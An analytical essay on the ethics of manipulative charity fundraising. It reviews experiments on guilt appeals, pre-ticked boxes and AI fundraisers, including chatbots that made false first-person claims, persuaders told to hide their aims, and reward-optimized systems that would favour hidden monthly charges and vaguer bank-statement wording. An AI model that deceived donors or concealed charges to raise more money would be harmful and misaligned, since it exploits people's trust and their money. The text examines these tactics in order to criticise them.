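| Just breaks even | £2.20 | £550 | £0 |
| Sends 80p of each pound to people with a fiftieth of the donor's income | £40 | £10,000 | +£9,450 |

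The last row assumes that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of money, as in the warm-glow formula. The value of an extra pound is then inversely proportional to how much a person already has. A pound is worth 50 times as much to someone living on £600 a year as to someone living on £30,000, so 80 pence is worth as much to the poorer person as £40 is to the richer one.

The threshold depends heavily on how bad people feel about refusing. If the line caused each refuser £2 of discomfort instead of 40 pence, an extra pound would have to do £7 worth of good. The doorstep campaign for the children's hospital left households $1.10 worse off on average and earned the hospital 24 cents per household. By the same method, each dollar earned would have needed to do about $4.60 worth of good to justify the campaign.

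A charity that helps very poor people could probably pass these tests. But fundraisers are poor judges of whether their own charity would pass, since few people work for a charity they think does little good.

Totals also don't show who bears the loss. In *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022) put a money value on how people feel when others learn what they did. In experiments on exercise and on work for charity, they asked people how much they would pay to have their performance made public, or to keep it private. Public recognition made people do more in every experiment, but it benefited those who did the most and hurt those who did the least. A later *Replication Report* reproduced the results of the charity experiment.

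So if a charity published every supporter's gift, pride and shame might roughly cancel out on average. But Maya, who is behind on her rent, would still be ashamed to see her name at the bottom of the list. Publishing gifts is not necessarily manipulation, but the guilt line has the same problem, because the visitors who feel worst may be those with the least to give.

A more serious problem with the calculation is that it would also justify theft. If a collector stole £5 from a commuter's pocket and gave it to the charity in the last row, recipients would gain £200 worth of help. The fundraiser can reply that the calculation leaves out the harms of frightening people and making them guard their belongings, but only thefts that people notice have these effects. Ruth didn't notice her second £10 leaving her account, and most people would think that made taking it worse.

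### New money and moved money

If a donor would otherwise have given the same £5 to another charity, the net charity's recipients gain money that would have helped that charity's recipients. Researchers therefore need to track donors' giving to other charities too, for long enough to see whether they cut back later.

*Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2017) uses unusually complete records from the accounts of 107,559 British donors who gave through the Charities Aid Foundation. The records cover 4.5 million gifts to more than 80,000 charities between 2009 and 2014. In those years the Disasters Emergency Committee, which raises money jointly for thirteen large aid charities, launched six national appeals. The researchers compared donations in the 20 weeks after each appeal with donations at other times, adjusting for the season and the day of the week.

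Weekly gifts to the aid charities were about 71% higher than usual over the 20 weeks. Gifts to other charities rose by 10% in the first five weeks and then fell below their usual level, so they hardly changed over the whole period. Total giving rose by almost 7%. If the aid charities had taken all their extra money from other charities, gifts to the others would have fallen by about 4.5%, and the data rule out a fall that large. However, gifts to health charities were about 5% lower than usual over the period.

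These donors give much more than most people, and just over half are in the top tenth of British donors. A disaster is also a new need, which may be why people give extra money for it. But Scharf and colleagues found that total giving also rose after annual telethons for continuing causes.

Meer (2017), in *Does fundraising create new giving?*, found a similar result on DonorsChoose, an American website where teachers ask for money for classroom projects. Sponsors there offer to match gifts to requests that qualify based on observable features. The matches generally increased giving to those requests without reducing giving to similar ones, either at the time or later. But the data came from one website, so they couldn't show whether donors gave less elsewhere.

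The evidence from Germany is less reassuring. In *Does online fundraising increase charitable giving?*, Adena and Hager (2020) randomly assigned 7,686 postal codes to receive Save the Children's fundraising videos on Facebook for two weeks in November 2017 or to receive none. They counted the charity's donations from each area until the end of the year, including gifts that didn't come through Facebook. Areas without the videos gave about €129 per million inhabitants per day, and the videos raised an extra €17.65. This increase is only marginally significant, but the number of gifts clearly rose.

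Adena and Hager also had records of online gifts to 23 similar charities. These charities appeared to lose either €25 or €59 per million inhabitants per day, depending on the method. Both figures are larger than Save the Children's gain, but they are so imprecise that the true loss could be zero. Giving to the 23 charities already differed between the two sets of areas before the campaign, which makes the comparison less reliable. Adena and Hager suggest that, if the loss is real, the videos may have taken advertising space from other charities, or regular donors may have switched to Save the Children and given less.

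These results suggest that a large public appeal mostly brings in new money, while an advertisement for one children's charity may take some money from its rivals. Suppose that half of the guilt line's £250 would otherwise have gone to an equally good charity. Recipients as a whole then get only £125 more, and donors lose only £125 more than they would have given away anyway. With the refusers' £300 added, each extra pound has to do £3.40 worth of good instead of £2.20. If the line only moved money between equally good charities, recipients would gain nothing to offset the visitors' guilt.

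Shifting a donation from one charity to another is worse still if the first charity would have done more with it. Nothing about a guilt trip makes it work better for charities that do more good, so if guilt trips raise money, they favor the charities most willing to use them.

None of these researchers tested whether manipulative requests take more from other charities than honest ones do. A hidden monthly payment probably takes little from them, because a donor can't cut her other gifts to offset one she doesn't know about. Indeed, the Republican campaigns' weekly box had no detectable effect on other donations to those campaigns. So this part of the fundraiser's defense may hold for the ticked box because Ruth doesn't know she is paying.

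### Donors who ought to give

If Singer is right that well-off people have a duty to give to the poor, the fundraiser can say that the guilt line only makes people do what they should have done already.

A general duty to help the poor doesn't require a donor to give £5 to this charity today. The donor may have given generously elsewhere last week, and the charity can't know. A fundraiser has a better case for manipulating Leo, who promised this charity £50 and never paid. Suppose she falsely tells him that a particular child will get malaria unless he pays tonight, and he pays. He has lost only money he owed, yet she still seems to have wronged him.

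Philosophers disagree about what makes manipulation wrong. It can't be harm alone, since Leo is no worse off than if he had kept his word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few people, if any, think manipulation is wrong only because it harms its target.

A more popular answer is that manipulation undermines autonomy, or a person's control over her own decisions. Sarah Buss has argued against this, pointing out that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that manipulation is common and often harmless, as in courtship. Manipulation can even help someone do what she has decided to do. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman has resolved to leave an abusive partner, and a friend manipulates her into not going back. The friend may be justified, but an honest way to help would still have been better.

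Massimo Renzo's account explains why Leo's debt doesn't settle whether the fundraiser may manipulate him. Renzo thinks a manipulator uses another person's ability to act on reasons as a tool for the manipulator's own ends. Leo weighs what he has heard and decides to pay, but the fundraiser has chosen what he hears so that his reasoning will lead him to pay £50. Renzo says this is wrong even when the manipulator wants what is good for the other person, because she is still imposing her end on him. The same seems to apply when she wants him to do his duty.

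Leo has also done what Renzo calls the right thing for the wrong reason. He ought to pay because he promised, but he pays because of a child the fundraiser made up. He would have had the same reason to pay if he had promised nothing, so the payment doesn't show that he takes his promises seriously. The fundraiser can fairly answer that a net works equally well whatever Leo's reason for paying, but that doesn't excuse deceiving him.

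Sophie Gibert disagrees that manipulation is wrong in itself. She argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it violates some other right. Her view fits Ruth's case, since Ruth never knowingly agreed to monthly payments. It is harder to name a right that the guilt line violates, so on Gibert's view a good cause would have less to outweigh there. Critics can reply that she has to identify a separate right violated in every clearly wrongful case.

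In a 2025 book, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a right not to be manipulated and applies it to AI, deepfakes and social pressure, among other things. He doubts that anyone can define manipulation exactly, but thinks the law needs only an approximate definition of the forms it should regulate. The ticked box would be easier to regulate than the guilt line, because regulators can see whether a box starts out ticked, whereas people disagree about how much guilt is fair.

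If donors have a right not to be manipulated, a fundraiser can't justify violating it just by showing that recipients gain slightly more than donors lose. The right could still give way in an emergency, such as a terrorist's hidden bomb, and a fundraiser could argue that malaria is also an emergency because it kills children. But a few pounds from one web page make only a small difference to the number of deaths, and she usually has other ways to raise the money.

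In *Manipulation in Work and Play*, Parmer distinguishes exceptions, which outweigh a wrong, from exemptions, which mean that no wrong is done. A good cause could only be an exception, so the fundraiser would still have a reason to prefer an honest method. Consent can provide an exemption. If a woman asks a charity to nag her until she has raised £500, the charity doesn't wrong her by phoning on the fifth evening.

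Even if a donor would approve of a technique on reflection, that is a weaker justification than consent, because she hasn't agreed to anything. A charity that is confident she would approve can usually ask her. It may be reluctant to ask because it suspects she would say no, or because the technique would stop working once she knew about it, but neither reason is evidence that she would approve.

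### Trust and the honest alternative

A trick damages trust only if people find out about it, so the claim that trust is safe is most plausible for tricks that donors never notice. By that reasoning, Ruth's hidden payments are easier to defend than an open guilt trip. This is a reason to doubt the whole defense, because it means that successful concealment counts in the charity's favor.

The charity also risks damaging people's trust in other charities if newspapers discover the trick, as may have happened in Britain after 2015. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. Donors to the net charity can't inspect the nets and have to rely on what it tells them, so they can reasonably expect more honesty from it than from a stranger selling a used car.

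Even if all four claims were true, the fundraiser would have to compare the guilt line with the best honest request she could make. In the example, the plain page raises £4 per visitor, so the charity could make up the missing £250 by showing it to 63 more people, if they gave at the same rate.

Finding those people can cost less than they give. Adena and Hager estimate that Save the Children's videos raised €1.45 for each euro spent on them. Some videos were meant to arouse empathy, and others to show that the charity was effective. The empathy videos drew more clicks, but by the end of the year donations did not reliably differ between the two kinds. A fundraiser who wants more money for nets can therefore try reaching more people, or telling them more about what the nets do, before deciding that she has to manipulate anyone.

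## Experiments with AI systems that ask for donations

A chatbot lets a charity talk to thousands of people at once and answer each person's questions and objections. The first such chatbots were trained on conversations in which one person tried to persuade another. For *Persuasion for Good* (2019), researchers paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to talk online about Save the Children. They randomly chose one worker in each pair to be the persuader and gave that person tips on persuasion. Afterwards, both workers privately entered how much of their payment they would donate. The 1,017 conversations became a standard resource for studying how people ask for money.

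In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used these conversations to build a chatbot called Jessie and tested it on 790 people. Jessie followed a fixed agenda. It sorted each message into one of 14 types, chose the next step and retrieved a sentence that a human persuader had written. Some participants saw the name "Jessie", and others saw "Jessie [bot]".

People who thought they were talking to a human were more likely to donate. The researchers randomized the name but not the belief, so this isn't clear evidence that the belief led people to donate. A smooth conversation might both convince someone that Jessie was human and make them want to give. The least generous group saw the human name but decided that Jessie was a bot. They may have resented the pretense, or disliked the clumsy replies that showed them that Jessie was a bot.

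Jessie's borrowed sentences were misleading too. In one conversation it wrote about what it would do "if I was raising my kids in Syria". It also promised to donate $2 itself and told a story about replacing birthday gifts with donations. A human persuader could have written all of these truthfully, but they were false coming from a chatbot. Under the trickery criterion, the version without the "[bot]" label was manipulative if its designers meant people to believe these statements.

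Language models have since made the fixed agenda unnecessary. They write their own replies to whatever the donor brings up and can recall far more facts about a charity than most fundraisers, so researchers can compare them with professionals.

### Claude and the canvassers

The most direct comparison of an AI system with human fundraisers is the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. Professional canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than a neutral chat, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised 21.3 pence more (95% confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0 pence), over three times the canvassers' effect.

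The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers paid them £140 an hour and offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the best. They told Claude to use one strategy, giving concrete facts about what individual donations achieve, like the net charity's statement that £10 pays for two nets. A typical conversation had five exchanges and took ten minutes.

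Claude raised 14.7 pence more per person than the canvassers, and the share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher. Even if each of those extra donors gave the full £1, they would account for only 6 of the 14.7 pence. Unless Claude put off many people who would have given to a canvasser, most of its advantage must have come from people who would have given a canvasser something but gave Claude more. They may resemble Carla, who gave the doorstep collector more than she wanted to, but nobody asked Claude's donors whether they would rather have given less.

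The canvassers also lacked some of their usual advantages, because people in a text chat didn't have to refuse them face to face. The result shows that Claude was better at fundraising by text, but canvassers might still do better in person.

After the conversation, people rated their partner on 14 items about seven ways of encouraging a donation. Claude scored higher than the canvassers on every item. The largest gaps, on a 100-point scale, were for helping people plan how they would act (15.0 points) and for building up from small commitments (12.6 points). People also rated Claude higher on making them imagine regretting not giving. If these ratings are accurate, Claude used some of the techniques that critics call manipulative, although the researchers had told it to stick to facts about impact. But Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people who felt convinced may have rated everything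 highly. People also found Claude more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, which is some evidence against heavy pressure. Still, people can enjoy a conversation and find it hard to say no.

The researchers did not tell people whether their partner was a human or an AI, or ask them to guess. Many of the donors would have wanted to know this before judging how the request was made.

### The same people four and a half months later

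In September 2026, about four and a half months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone back, gave them another £1 and asked how much they would donate to Save the Children. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this new decision. People who had talked to Claude gave 1.4 pence more than people who had talked to a canvasser, with a confidence interval from 2.2 pence less to 5.0 pence more.

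This is one of the few experiments on AI fundraising that measured anything after the first donation. If Claude's donors had come to feel cheated and the canvassers' donors had not, Claude's donors should have given noticeably less the second time. The result makes a gap of more than about 2 pence unlikely. But people who resented the first conversation may have ignored the invitation, and a person can regret an earlier gift and still think well of Save the Children. The researchers also did not preregister a plan for the follow-up.

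It is also a little surprising that the effect disappeared, because facts about what a donation achieves should still be a reason to give months later. Perhaps people forgot the facts, or perhaps the conversation itself, rather than the facts, had moved them to give.

### Claims that nobody checks

The other three experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measured people's attitudes to British policies instead of their donations. AI systems changed people's views more than ordinary people did, and more than canvassers or elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The main reason seems to be the amount of information the AI systems supplied. Debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to reply, while the AI systems averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems did no better than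 debaters who had trained against them.

The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

The researchers measured accuracy with an automated system that extracted each claim and checked it by searching the web. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in attitude. People could hardly tell them apart, as the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. Some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less so.

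Nobody randomized accuracy, so these are correlations, and they come from conversations about policy. A donor with money at stake might check claims more carefully, though a ten-minute chat leaves little time for that. If the finding applies to donations, asking donors whether a request was honest will not reveal whether it was. Suppose the net charity's chatbot tells visitors that £10 pays for five nets when it pays for two. Donors would probably be pleased with what they had learned, and the charity would find the error only by checking the transcripts.

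The speed of the messages is also relevant to the bypassed-reason criterion. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may have had less chance to argue back against a stream of long, instant replies. Views that people adopt without much thought usually fade faster, but the AI systems' effects did not fade faster than the human persuaders'. Five to ten months later, 14% of the AI systems' original effect on attitudes remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders', though the human effect was by then too small to distinguish from zero.

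### Eight ways to get people to act

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) compared eight strategies for getting people to act. In the second of two experiments, AI models talked to British adults about a real petition on a subject such as child poverty or protecting trees. People who signed had to enter their name and email address on a separate page. The example lines in the table are invented and show how each strategy might sound coming from the net charity.

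| Strategy | Example | Increase in petition signing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | "Picture a mother sitting up all night with a feverish child." | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Planning | "When will you do it? As soon as we finish here?" | 21.2 |
| Identity | "You sound like someone who acts on your values." | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Escalating commitment | "So you agree it matters. Would you help if it cost very little?" | 20.6 |
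| Anticipated regret | "How will you feel tonight if you did nothing?" | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | "The mosquitoes that spread malaria mostly bite at night." | 16.2 |
| Facts about impact | "£10 pays for two nets." | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Any of the above, as the AI chooses | – | 23.7 |

Facts about the issue changed attitudes the most but produced the fewest signatures. Across the eight strategies, the effect on people's attitudes toward a petition did not correlate significantly with the effect on whether they signed it. The same was true in the first experiment, across 15 combinations of AI model and prompt. These results are a reason to be cautious about applying research on attitudes, including the accuracy finding, to donations.

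The strategies differed less in their effects than their descriptions suggest, with the weakest achieving about two thirds of the effect of the strongest. Other research also suggests that the choice of tactic has a limited effect. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* found that in the conversations from *Persuasion for Good*, the persuaders' tactics explained very little about who gave. Genç and colleagues tested eight chatbot personalities and found no significant effect on whether people donated. If this holds for fundraising, a charity would lose little money by telling its chatbot not to make people anticipate regret.

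The petition experiments provide only limited evidence about giving money. In the first, 8,000 people received bonuses of between 50 pence and £4 and could donate some of this to the organization behind the petition. Talking to the AI raised donations by 4.9% of the bonus, or about 8 pence. This increase is much smaller than the one Claude achieved for Save the Children, perhaps because the AI models were asking for signatures and the donation was an extra. In the second experiment, people decided where to send 25 pence that they couldn't keep. The AI increased the share who chose the petition's organization by 6.1 percentage points. Neither experiment tested the eight strategies on people's own money, so they don't show whether appealing to anticipated regret raises more money than presenting facts about impact.

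The strategies changed behavior mainly among people who already supported the petition. This makes them look less manipulative, because many of these people were acting on a view they already held. Signing may even have brought them closer to Noggle's ideal, if they had meant to sign and never got round to it. But supporters are also the easiest people to trap with escalating commitments, because once they have agreed that a cause matters, they may find it embarrassing to do nothing.

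The researchers asked people how strongly they had experienced each of these influences, including anticipated regret, which here meant imagining being sorry for not signing. They didn't measure whether people were sorry that they had signed. They had also told every AI model not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. A charity that gave its chatbot this instruction would meet the part of Susser and colleagues' definition that requires an intention to hide the influence, although many people would probably guess the purpose once the petition appeared. The researchers debriefed everyone at the end. If they had then let people withdraw their signatures, the number of withdrawals would have directly tested the later-judgment criterion.

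### Tailoring the appeal to the reader

A language model can also write a different appeal for every reader. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* tested this with Twitter-style posts for six American cancer charities. Each participant read six posts and divided a 10-cent bonus among the charities and themselves. A language model wrote half of the posts. Students and researchers trained in behavioral science wrote the other half in the first experiment, and ordinary Americans competing for $10 prizes wrote them in the second.

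| Average share of the bonus given to each post | First experiment (658 people) | Second experiment (642 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.7% | 10.5% |
| Written by a language model | 14.2% | 13.3% |

Some posts matched the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some were "falsely personalized", meaning written for a different kind of reader. For example, an older religious conservative might see a post written for a young, secular left-winger. In the first experiment, matched posts raised no more than generic ones, but mismatched posts lowered donations. In the second, matched posts raised more than generic ones (13.7% of the bonus compared with 11.1%), and mismatched posts did about as well as generic ones. So personalization may raise donations slightly, and mismatched posts may lower them slightly.

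At these stakes, the model's advantage was worth less than a third of a cent per post. The charities were also competing for the same ten cents, so a better post could succeed partly by taking money from the others. The readers did not know that the researchers had chosen some posts to fit their religion and politics. They might not have minded when it affected only a few cents for cancer research. The hidden-influence and later-judgment criteria depend on whether readers would have minded once they found out, but the researchers measured only donations, likes and how persuasive the posts seemed.

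In *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*, White, Allen and colleagues (2025) deliberately tried to change how people donated. They asked 1,952 people to divide $1 between their favorite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets. A personalized conversation with a language model increased the amount given to the foundation by 46.6% compared with a control conversation, and a fixed message from the model increased it by 28.7%. A later version of the paper, *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, reports almost the same results.

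Unlike the fixed message, the conversation was interactive as well as personalized, so the experiment can't show how much personalization contributed. The later version of the paper attributes the increase to compelling evidence. If the evidence was accurate, this is a good example of legitimate persuasion, because people learned something relevant and changed their minds. The conversations also changed people's moral attitudes to giving.

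However, participants could not keep the dollar, so the experiment doesn't show that the AI can persuade people to give up their own money. Every cent the nets gained came from a charity the participant had named as her favorite. A woman who gives to the hospice that cared for her mother might agree that nets save more lives and still feel, the next day, that a chatbot had talked her out of something important. Researchers could test for this kind of regret by letting participants change the split a week later.

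Evidence from real donors is scarcer and less impressive. *AI-personalized upsell copy* describes a test by Fundraise Up, a company that runs donation pages for charities. Just before people completed a one-time gift, the page invited them to give monthly instead. AI adapted the wording of the invitation to each charity's mission and programs, but this did not increase monthly giving. The company tailored the message to the charity rather than the donor, and a line of text on a payment page is a much weaker influence than a ten-minute conversation. Still, Fundraise Up sells these pages and had no reason to play down a success.

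### Knowing that an AI wrote the request

In several experiments, researchers told only some participants that AI was involved in a request. In *AI helps until you say it does*, Niu, Wang and colleagues found that fundraising letters written by AI and by people increased donations about equally. The increase disappeared when readers learned that AI had written, or even just edited, a letter.

Mansouri, Niessen-Ruenzi and Sepehri (2026), in *AI-Generated Fundraising Campaigns*, found an even larger penalty when donors knew about the AI. Among more than 117,000 campaigns on GoFundMe, a website where people raise money for themselves or others, those whose text most resembled AI writing raised more. That could be because organizers who use AI are also better at promoting their campaigns, but AI-written campaigns also did better in a randomized online experiment. When donors knew about the AI,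 however, these campaigns raised less than the ones written by people.

The AI-written letters raised extra money only when readers didn't know who had written them, which seems to meet Strudler's condition for manipulation. But readers may have reacted to something other than whether the letter was true. A mother who asks for help with her son's medical bills has the same bills if AI corrects her grammar. Some readers may dislike AI on principle, and others may take its use as a sign that the campaign is a scam.

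A third set of experiments had more favorable results. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes research by Thomas Talhelm and colleagues at Renmin University of China, in which everyone who read an AI-generated appeal knew that AI had generated it. In the first experiment, 345 people read about a seriously ill girl and could give her up to 100 tokens, which the researchers later converted into money. The story was told either in the first person, as if the girl were speaking, or in the third person.

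| Average gift out of 100 tokens | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|
| AI fundraiser | 69.8 | 44.8 |
| Human fundraiser | 50.2 | 74.7 |

Talhelm had expected first-person appeals from an AI to sound strange, but they worked much better than third-person ones. AI messages that tried to pass as human did worse than openly labeled ones. Chicago Booth takes this to mean that a fundraiser can be both open and effective. But in the table, the best human version raised slightly more than the best AI version, though the difference could be due to chance. The human fundraiser also did better on a simple average of the two versions.

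The differences of about 25 tokens are also very large for a change of pronoun. They appeared only when the appeal described one identifiable person rather than an anonymous group. Replications have already cast doubt on whether identified victims attract more money, so these results need repeating before a charity relies on them.

If these findings hold up, they raise a problem under the trickery criterion. Readers who see a label saying that AI wrote the appeal still can't tell whether the girl exists. When a real patient has approved the words, the AI is her ghostwriter. But the girl in the experiment was fictional, and an AI that writes "I am ill and need your help" for someone who doesn't exist can mislead readers in the same way as an unlabeled synthetic photograph.

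Talhelm's participants also thought human fundraisers had more manipulative intentions than AI ones, even when the appeals were identical. These judgments don't establish which kind of fundraiser manipulates more.

### Knowing what the AI is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared telling people that they are talking to an AI with also telling them what it is for. In their experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice, and another saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. The third group saw the label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for the policy using facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade.

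| Notice | Average change in support for the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no difference, probably because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, including the one with no label, at least 98% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. This may explain why disclosure matters more for letters, whose readers often can't tell who wrote them. It also suggests that many donors who talked to Claude guessed it was an AI, although some people in that experiment were talking to a human.

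Revealing the instructions halved the chatbot's effect. People who had read them rated the conversation as more manipulative, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale. They also thought the campaign's methods were less acceptable and that it should face stronger penalties. The chatbot had received the same instructions in every group, and its software had no information about which notice a person had seen. The people who had read nothing rated the conversation as less manipulative because they knew less about it. Lack of information could also explain why people enjoyed talking to Claude or trusted Talhelm's AI fundraiser, so their ratings are weak evidence of what they would think if they knew how the system worked.

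In the research on defaults, by contrast, an explanation hardly weakened the effect. One difference is that the card revealed that the chatbot had been told to hide its aim. The card also revealed the aim and the method, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which of the three put people off. A chatbot with no instruction to hide its aim might lose much less of its effect by being open. The lost half also doesn't measure how much of the original effect was manipulation, because people who distrust a speaker may dismiss true and relevant facts too.

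It isn't clear how far the result applies to donations. A chatbot that argues for a policy can keep its purpose vague, but one that raises money eventually has to ask for it. An early notice would still give people a chance to leave before the request, as the flyer on the doorknob did. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr couldn't measure whether people would leave, because participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot before they could move on.

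## What happens when a system is rewarded for donations

The chatbots in those experiments followed instructions that researchers had written. A charity could instead reward a system for donations and let the results decide what it writes. For the net charity's web page, the process might look like this:

1. A language model writes 20 versions of the request.
2. The page shows each visitor one version at random.
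3. A program records the average gift per visitor for each version.
4. The program drops the worst 15 versions, and the model writes 15 new ones that resemble the best five.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat every day.
6. Once there is enough data, the program compares versions separately for different kinds of visitor and shows each kind its own winner.

Developers can also adjust the model itself, so that it becomes more likely to write whatever scored well. This is called reinforcement learning.

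The program records only the amounts, so it can select a manipulative request even if nobody wants it to. If the guilt line adds 26 pence per visitor and the true sentence about nets adds 25 pence, the program keeps the guilt line.

### Choosing donors as well as words

The last step requires a way to predict who will respond to what. *Optimal Targeting in Fundraising* (Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues, 2021) used machine learning to predict this for unrequested gifts like Falk's postcards. A Catholic fundraiser in a German urban area mailed its yearly appeal to 2,354 past donors and 17,425 people who had never given. Some people in each group, chosen at random, also got three folded flower cards with envelopes, which added €1.16 to the cost of a letter. Among past donors, the cards raised donations by an average of €1.22 per person. This barely covered the cost of the cards, and the increase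 could be due to chance.

This average concealed large differences. The researchers estimated that the cards raised gifts by at least €17.99 among the 5% of past donors who responded best, and lowered them by at least €11.59 among the 5% who responded worst. They then had a computer search for a rule about who should get cards, based on people's giving history, age, sex and marital status, and on what Google Maps showed near their homes. The best rule is the one with the highest average value of

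p × (d − c)

where p is 1 if a person gets the cards and 0 if she doesn't, d is the extra money the cards bring in from people like her, and c is the cost of the cards.

The resulting rule sent cards to a third of past donors. When the researchers tested the rule on people whose data the computer had not used to find it, it raised €2.20 (about 14%) more per past donor, after costs, than sending no cards. The gain lasted when the researchers included the following year's gifts, so donors had not just given early. Among people who had never given, the rule did no better than sending no cards.

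Targeting spares many people cards they don't want, but the formula doesn't include why someone gives more. Some of the chosen donors may have liked the cards, and others may resemble Walter, who can't bear to leave a favor unreturned. Rudinow's definition requires someone to suppose that Walter has this weakness. Nobody had to suppose it here, because the computer only had to find that people with similar records gave more when they got cards.

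Charities could also target donors by how much they care about what others give. Drouvelis and Marx (2020), in *Dimensions of Donation Preferences*, paid 166 people for solving word puzzles and multiplication problems, then asked them to give some of the money to a local children's hospice under various conditions. People gave more when they learned that others had given more, but the total the hospice received made no difference to them. Drouvelis and Marx concluded that people were trying to follow a social norm they were unsure about. In their model, a person gives

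g = n − 1/α

or nothing if that is below zero. Here n is what she thinks people should give, and α is how much she minds falling short of it. If n is £1.50 and α is 2, she gives £1. If she comes to believe that people should give £1.80, she gives £1.30. Taken literally, the model also implies that she ends up 30 pence worse off, because the extra gift only keeps her as close to the norm as she was before.

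Drouvelis and Marx used the model to predict how much different appeals would raise. With no information about others' gifts, people would give an average of 98 pence. Telling everyone the true average would lower this to 89 pence, because many people had overestimated what others gave. The best free strategy was to first ask the people who ignore what others give, and then tell everyone else only that group's average. This group gives relatively large amounts, and the model predicted that the strategy would raise £1.29 per person, about 30% more than giving no information.

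Nobody has tested this strategy in a real campaign, and Drouvelis and Marx point out that a charity would need to know in advance which donors follow others. Past gifts or a conversation with a chatbot might reveal that. The announced average would be true, but it would mislead anyone who took it as typical. A program that scored appeals by money raised would rank it above the representative average, which the model predicts would raise 40 pence less.

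### Pursuing a donation over several turns

Language models can also adjust their approach during a conversation. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two models ask simulated donors for part of a $2 payment. Models now often work through long tasks by using software tools and reasoning about each result before the next step. The researchers had the models treat the conversation the same way, sending each message as if it were a command to a tool and receiving the donor's reply as the result.

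With no extra training, both models raised more in the new format than in an ordinary chat where they also reasoned before replying. Average gifts rose by 12.3% for Qwen3.8-Flash, from 68 to 76 cents, and by 3.7% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. With some donors, a model opened by mentioning an amount below $1 in the ordinary chat but not in the new format. These donors gave 16 to 21 cents more in the new format, which fits the earlier finding that saying "even a penny will help" leads to smaller gifts.

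The researchers told the models never to invent facts, but their instructions listed logical appeals, emotional appeals and requests for a small initial commitment as equally acceptable strategies. The score depended only on whether a donor gave and how much. The donors were simulated, so there were no real people who could regret giving.

### Subtracting refunds and lost supporters

An obvious fix is to include what happens after the donation in the reward. In this invented example, message B raises more than message A on the first day, but more of its donors ask for refunds. It also causes an extra 3% of the people who see it to unsubscribe, each of whom would have given £20 in future.

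| Per person asked | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Raised on the first day | £3.00 | £3.30 |
| Refunds (1% and 7% of the money) | −£0.03 | −£0.23 |
| Future gifts lost | – | −£0.60 |
| Net value | £2.97 | £2.47 |

A program that counts only first-day revenue will keep B, which is ahead by 30 pence. Once it subtracts refunds and lost gifts, A is ahead by 50 pence. The charity can reach this result without a theory of manipulation, but it needs to know what a subscriber is worth. If each were worth less than about £3.30, B would still be ahead.

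Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, trained a persuader with a similar score. After each exchange, their system estimated the donor's personality and chose one of 27 strategies. Its reward was

R = 0.4a + 0.4d − 0.2m

where a measures agreement to donate, d measures the donation and m is a penalty if the donor changes her mind. In tests that relied largely on simulated donors, adding the penalty reduced the number who agreed and then backed out, and slightly increased donations.

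A system can reduce this penalty by asking only for what people are happy to give, or by making it awkward to back out. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia's thank-you email seems to have worked partly through that awkwardness, so a fall in broken promises doesn't show that donors gave more willingly.

### Payments that donors never notice

Donors only ask for refunds or unsubscribe over things they know about. Suppose message C is message A plus a pre-ticked box for giving £10 a month, and three in every 100 visitors sign up without noticing. One of them later notices the first extra payment, gets a refund and unsubscribes, which costs the charity £20 in future gifts. The other two never notice. The table leaves out any later gifts that both messages would bring in.

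| Period the score covers | Net value of A | Net value of C |
|---|---|---|
| One month | £2.97 | £2.97 |
| One year | £2.97 | £4.97 |
| Three years | £2.97 | £9.77 |

Scoring over a longer period makes concealment more profitable here, although it should usually be fairer to donors because regret takes time to appear. If the third donor also failed to notice the charge, C would gain another £1.30 per visitor over the first year. A system that could choose how the charge appears on bank statements would therefore score higher by making the description vaguer.

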